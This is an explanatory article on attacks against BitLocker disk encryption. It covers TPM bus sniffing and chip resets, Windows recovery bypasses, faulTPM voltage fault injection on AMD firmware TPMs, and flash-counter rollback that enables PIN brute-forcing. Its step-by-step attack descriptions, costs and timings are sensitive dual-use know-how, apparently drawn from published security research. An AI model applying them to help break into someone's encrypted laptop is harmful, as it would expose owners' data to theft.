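A startup PIN stops both attacks on a stolen machine that is switched off, because the TPM will not release the volume master key without it. A thief listening on the bus has no key to record, and one who resets the TPM and reproduces the PCR values still needs the PIN. The TPM's lockout limits the guesses, although Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports that some PCs allow much faster guessing. A startup key on a USB stick also prevents an unattended unlock, as long as the thief does not have the stick.

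The key still crosses the bus unencrypted after the owner enters the PIN. Nurmi notes that an attacker listening at that moment can record it, and Wetzels suggests that an intruder could hide a small recording device in the laptop and collect it later. An employee who knows the PIN but lacks administrator rights can also record the key on their own work laptop and use it to modify Windows from outside, as SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024) discusses. Encrypting the bus would therefore be useful even on machines with a PIN.

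Microsoft has long held that TPM-only mode is not meant to withstand these attacks. When Pulse Security reported its results, Microsoft replied that they were not new, that they applied to every discrete TPM, and that since 2008 it had advised concerned customers to require authentication before startup. It closed the case without further action.

Yet TPM-only remains the default. Microsoft says a PIN inconveniences users, locks people who forget it out of their data until a support team finds the recovery key, and prevents administrators from restarting a machine remotely unless someone is there to type it. The Network Unlock feature avoids the last problem, but only for machines with a wired connection to a suitable company server.

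These drawbacks are easier for a company to manage than for a home user, who has no support team. Compass Security notes that Windows 11 turns BitLocker on by default in TPM-only mode, so many owners have never chosen a level of protection. The default stops a thief who only removes the disk and plugs it into another computer. Owners who want more protection can add a PIN, but SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023) points out that this requires enabling and editing Windows group policies. The default is hard to defend for a business laptop with a discrete TPM, since an attack can take 43 seconds and use $10 of equipment. Werling and colleagues recommend adding a PIN or password to every such machine.

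### Flaws in Windows itself

Some attacks expose BitLocker disks while the TPM works as designed. The TPM releases the key to genuine Microsoft software, and a bug in that software lets the attacker in. YellowKey, which became public in May 2026, exploited the Windows recovery environment. Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) states that TPM+PIN blocks YellowKey, and Okemwa's *Windows 11's June update shuts down an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched it in June. According to Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-45585 YellowKey Unpatched Windows 11 BitLocker Bypass via WinRE*, the researcher behind YellowKey claims to have a version that defeats a PIN but has not released it. Harper's *Nightmare-Eclipse Drops Another BitLocker Bypass After YellowKey Patch* (2026) reported another bypass from the same researcher within days of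 the update. FastUnlock, which appeared in November, lets someone run programs on a locked PC without signing in. KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass* reported on 22 November that Microsoft had not yet fixed it. A startup PIN keeps a thief from reaching the lock screen if the computer is switched off, but not if it is stolen while running.

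## Is a TPM inside the processor safer?

A firmware TPM has no TPM bus for a thief to listen to and no separate chip to restart, so the cheap attacks on discrete TPMs don't work on it. But it depends on the rest of the computer for its processor and storage, and researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have exploited both. In 2023 they took over the coprocessor that runs AMD's firmware TPM and decrypted everything the TPM held. In November 2026 they showed that an attacker can reset a firmware TPM's count of wrong PINs without learning any of its keys.

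### From a voltage fault to the TPM's keys

AMD's security coprocessor starts before the main processor cores. It first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter. That code loads a public key from the motherboard's flash chip, hashes it and compares the hash with a stored value. If they match, the coprocessor uses the key to check the signatures on the rest of its firmware, which includes the TPM program. An attacker can easily write a different key and firmware to the flash chip, but the comparison should then fail.

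Voltage fault injection briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error that an attacker can exploit. AMD processors adjust their voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the motherboard, and an attacker who connects to the wires between them can send commands too. If the voltage dips while the coprocessor is checking a key, it may accept a false one. Most attempts fail, so the attacker's equipment restarts the machine and tries again until one succeeds. Robert Buhren and colleagues demonstrated this on AMD server processors in 2021.

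Jacob and colleagues adapted the method to desktops and laptops and used it to reach the TPM:

1. They wrote their own signing key to the flash chip, along with a small program signed with it.
2. A voltage fault made the coprocessor accept the key and run the program.
3. The program computed the value from which the TPM's storage keys derive and sent it over the flash chip's bus, where the researchers recorded it.
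4. On another computer, they derived the storage keys, decrypted a copy of the TPM's saved state, and used the contents to open sealed objects from the disk.

The storage keys derive from a 128-bit secret, S, which is different in every processor. The coprocessor's firmware can use S as a key but is not supposed to be able to read it. To derive the storage keys, the firmware first decrypts a fixed constant c:

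seed = AES-decrypt(S, c)

It then combines the seed with values that an attacker can find in the firmware to produce two keys, one to encrypt the TPM's state and one to detect tampering. An attacker who has the seed can therefore derive both keys without S.

On older processors the researchers also obtained S. They could run an encryption with a key that straddled two areas of memory, so that they knew 15 of its 16 bytes and the remaining byte belonged to S. They found that byte by comparing the output with the 256 possible results, then shifted the key's position by one byte to find the next. Recovering all of S this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 comparisons, whereas guessing it whole would take up to 2^128. AMD's Zen 3 processors reject such misaligned keys, but the attack still worked on them because it needed only the seed.

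PCR values and PINs offer no protection once an attacker has decrypted the TPM's saved state. The TPM encrypts a sealed object with keys derived from a seed in that state. Its program checks the PCR values and PIN separately, and they play no part in the encryption, so the attacker can open the object without running the program.

The full attack worked on a Lenovo IdeaPad laptop with a Zen 3 processor and on an ASRock desktop board with either a Zen 3 or a Zen 2 processor. The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new device. Repeating the attack on the same device took only about 15 minutes, because the processor's secret never changes. An attacker could therefore extract the secret before a laptop reaches its user and return later just to copy the flash chip.

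AMD's August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, rated the flaw high severity and listed Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors as affected. AMD replied that the attack requires prolonged access to each machine and that its threat model for these products excludes physical attacks. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with disk encryption, which exists largely to protect stolen laptops. AMD offered no firmware update of its own, but suggested that computer makers investigate a defence on machines with a separate security controller. Jacob and colleagues had expected that a full fix would need new hardware or new read-only code, and so would arrive with a later processor generation at the earliest.

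They did not test Intel's firmware TPM, and Intel has added circuits to its coprocessor that detect this kind of fault.

### Why BitLocker kept some protection

BitLocker's TPM-only mode failed completely. In TPM+PIN mode, BitLocker encrypts the volume master key with a key computed from the PIN before the TPM seals it, so an attacker who defeats the TPM still has to find the PIN.

The lockout no longer limits PIN guesses, because the attacker can make them on another computer. BitLocker slows each guess by running the PIN through 1,048,576 rounds of SHA-256, which limits a graphics processor to about 1,000 guesses a second. At that rate, trying all million six-digit PINs takes about 17 minutes. A numeric PIN gives almost no protection once an attacker has broken the TPM, but a long passphrase can still protect the disk. Jacob and colleagues estimate that a ten-character password would take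 34 minutes to crack and a twenty-character one 2.1 years.

Those estimates assume that people choose predictable passwords. The researchers estimate that ten digits chosen by a person would take 33 seconds to guess. Ten random digits would take up to 116 days at the same speed.

At the time, the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll gave no protection against this attack. It generated a random secret to unlock the disk and had the TPM seal that secret directly. The PIN was only a condition the TPM checked before releasing the secret, so even a very long PIN would not have delayed the attacker. Jacob and colleagues proposed making the PIN part of the passphrase that protects the disk key, and the tool's maintainers quickly began discussing fixes with them.

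The TPM specification could require every TPM to encrypt sealed objects with the PIN. But a policy could not then accept another condition in place of the PIN, since the TPM would always need the PIN to decrypt the object. The slow calculation that protects a short PIN might also be too demanding for a small discrete chip.

Jacob and colleagues conclude that on a vulnerable AMD machine, a reasonable passphrase without a TPM protects the disk better than a TPM with a numeric PIN. Using the TPM with an equally strong passphrase is better still. An attacker who tricks the owner into revealing the passphrase can start Windows but must then get past the login screen, and must also break the TPM to decrypt the disk elsewhere.

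### Restoring an old count of wrong guesses

A thief who cannot read or edit a firmware TPM's encrypted state can still copy it and write the copy back later. In this attack, called rollback, the old copy passes every integrity check because the TPM produced it. The saved state includes the count of wrong PINs, so a thief could make 32 guesses, restore the copy and make 32 more.

The usual defence is a counter that only goes up. The TPM's encrypted state contains one copy of the count, and the computer keeps another where an attacker cannot turn it back. If the two differ at startup, the saved state is out of date. Many recent laptops keep the second copy in the flash chip itself, using a feature called a replay-protected monotonic counter. The processor sends a fresh random number with each request for the counter's value, and the chip signs the random number and the value together with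 a secret key it shares with the processor, so an attacker cannot reuse an old reply.

In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues first tried simple rollback on nine computers. They copied the flash chip's contents, changed the TPM's state (for example by entering a wrong PIN), and wrote the old copy back. Seven detected the change and reset the TPM, and BitLocker then required the recovery key. Two AMD desktops, from 2019 and 2024, accepted the old state.

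| Processor | Counter in the flash chip | Computers tested | Simple rollback | More advanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | 2 | Detected | Succeeded on one laptop by blocking counter updates |
| AMD | No | 2 | Accepted | Not needed |
| Intel | Yes | 2 | Detected | Succeeded on one laptop by forging counter values |
| Intel | No | 3 | Detected | None demonstrated |

The Intel machines without a flash counter probably rely on a timer-based counter inside Intel's coprocessor. AMD appears to have no equivalent, but two desktops are too few to establish this for all its processors.

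To get past the flash counters, the researchers removed the flash chip and placed a small circuit board, with a microcontroller costing about $5, between it and the motherboard. AMD's firmware sends the flash chip a command to increase the counter but never reads the new value back to check it. The chip signs its reply only when the processor reads the value, so the board can block the command and return an unsigned message reporting success. The counter stays unchanged, and the old state still matches at the next start. This should work with any manufacturer's flash chip. The researchers also expect it to work when Microsoft's Pluton serves as the TPM, because they saw the same unchecked updates there.

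Intel's firmware does read the counter back, so the researchers had to forge the signed reply. They could do this because a brief voltage drop caused flash chips from Winbond, the largest maker of this type of memory, to output the key used to sign counter values. Extracting the key took about a second. The processor is supposed to help create a new signing key for each session by sending the chip a random value, but Intel's firmware sent the same value at every start, so a leaked key still worked after a restart.

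The researchers found another flaw in counters from all three flash makers they tested. The counters are supposed to only increase, but they returned to zero after reaching their maximum of 4,294,967,295. Reaching the maximum took about four weeks of constant updates on a Winbond chip and about six on the others, so this flaw is much less useful to a thief.

### Guessing a million PINs

Rollback doesn't reveal the TPM's keys, so the attacker still has to type every guess into the target computer. BitLocker PINs are six digits long by default. At the lockout's usual rate of one guess every ten minutes, trying all one million possible PINs takes about 19 years.

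On a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor and a Winbond flash chip, the researchers' equipment typed PINs at the BitLocker prompt and restored the old count at each restart. It tried 236 PINs in 6 minutes and 55 seconds, or 34.1 a minute:

1,000,000 ÷ 34.1 per minute ≈ 29,300 minutes, or about 20 days

Both totals are worst cases, and the average search takes half as long. With this laptop's slower, two-hour lockout, the full search would have taken 228 years, but rollback makes the setting irrelevant.

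Windows Hello, which lets users sign in to Windows with a PIN, was slower to attack because Windows forces a restart after five wrong guesses. On an HP OmniBook 3 with an AMD processor and an encrypted disk, the equipment tried 236 PINs in 57 minutes. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 40 hours, compared with 69 days under the documented lockout. Windows' own delays after a restart also disappeared. The researchers say a recovered Hello PIN could also unlock keys tied to the device and sign the attacker in to an employer's systems, but they did not test this.

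The researchers had set both PINs themselves and started guessing close to them, so the 20 days and 40 hours are calculations. A complete search for a six-digit BitLocker PIN would need about 31,000 restarts. The Hello figure also leaves out 22 minutes during which the automation was stuck. A determined attacker could probably solve these engineering problems, since each cycle repeats the previous one with different PINs. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that the researchers had to slow each laptop's connection to its flash chip because their board could not keep up.

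Each additional digit makes the search ten times longer. An eight-digit BitLocker PIN would take up to six years to find, and a six-digit Hello PIN up to 168 days. Werling and colleagues recommend adding two digits to the default minimum for each. They also propose that Windows make the lockout permanent after 32 failures, since a user who has forgotten the PIN can reset it through a Microsoft account.

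### How the manufacturers responded

AMD learned of the missing check in February 2026 and had not committed to a fix when the researchers finished their paper. The Hacker News has since reported that AMD confirmed the firmware flaw on 17 November and plans fixes for most of the affected chips between then and February 2027. The researchers suggest reading the counter back, which would protect only machines that have a flash counter. AMD machines without one need some other defence against rollback, a problem the researchers reported to AMD only in November. They argue that such machines fall short of Microsoft's hardware requirements for Windows, which call for rollback protection.

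Winbond is evaluating the key leak and may revise its chip, but it has not promised a fix or a date. A revised chip would not fix the ones already in laptops. Intel first rejected the report about its repeated value, then reopened the case and classed the problem as a weakness rather than a vulnerability, because it matters only after a Winbond chip has leaked its key. The researchers accept that description and suggest that Intel return to its older, internal rollback protection on machines with Winbond chips.

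Microsoft rated the Hello attack as moderate in severity, below its threshold for an immediate fix. It agreed to raise the recommended minimum Hello PIN length to six digits. A different Microsoft team is handling the BitLocker attack, which the researchers reported in September.

### Discrete or firmware?

The Berlin researchers have disagreed about which design is safer. Jacob and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a firmware TPM is better for a disk that unlocks without a PIN, because faulTPM is harder to carry out than listening to a bus. For most other purposes they preferred a discrete TPM. To their knowledge, nobody had extracted a discrete TPM's complete state, so it better protected private keys that should never leave the TPM. Its limit on PIN guesses also still worked, so short PINs remained useful.

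Two of the four, Werling and Seifert, later favoured integrated TPMs in *Not Discrete Enough*, the paper on resetting discrete chips with a few dollars' worth of cable. But the reset attack does not defeat a PIN, so it mainly strengthens the argument against discrete TPMs in TPM-only mode, where the 2023 paper had already preferred firmware. The published attacks on BitLocker give different answers for the two modes:

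| BitLocker mode | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| TPM-only | 43 seconds by listening, or under ten minutes by resetting the chip | Two to three hours with faulTPM, on AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 |
| TPM with a six-digit PIN | Up to 19 years of guessing | Up to 17 minutes of guessing after faulTPM, or up to 20 days with rollback |

For a stolen laptop with a short PIN, the discrete TPM therefore has the better record. A long passphrase narrows the gap, since it can withstand guessing even after faulTPM. Servers that require a PIN can't restart unattended, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that this makes discrete TPMs a poor fit for encrypting server disks.

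The case for using a discrete TPM is weaker for protecting keys than for protecting PINs. Although neither ROCA nor TPM-Fail exposed a chip's whole state, both recovered individual private keys from discrete TPMs.

In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues still describe the move to firmware TPMs as a security benefit, because TPM commands no longer cross an exposed bus. But they object that manufacturers then put the rollback counter in the flash chip. This made part of the lockout depend again on a bus that an attacker can reach, and made the TPM depend on a memory maker's cryptography. It also made repairs harder. When the flash chip on the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they could not replace it, because the processor would accept only the key it shared with the old chip.

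None of the three Intel machines without flash counters accepted an old state, which suggests that a firmware TPM can keep this protection inside the processor. However, the researchers tried only simple rollback on them. Buyers would have trouble choosing such a machine, since manufacturers seldom disclose which flash chip a laptop contains or whether it uses the counter. On some AMD systems, Linux can report whether the counter is active. On Intel systems, the researchers know of no way to find out except by opening the case and examining the motherboard and its bus.
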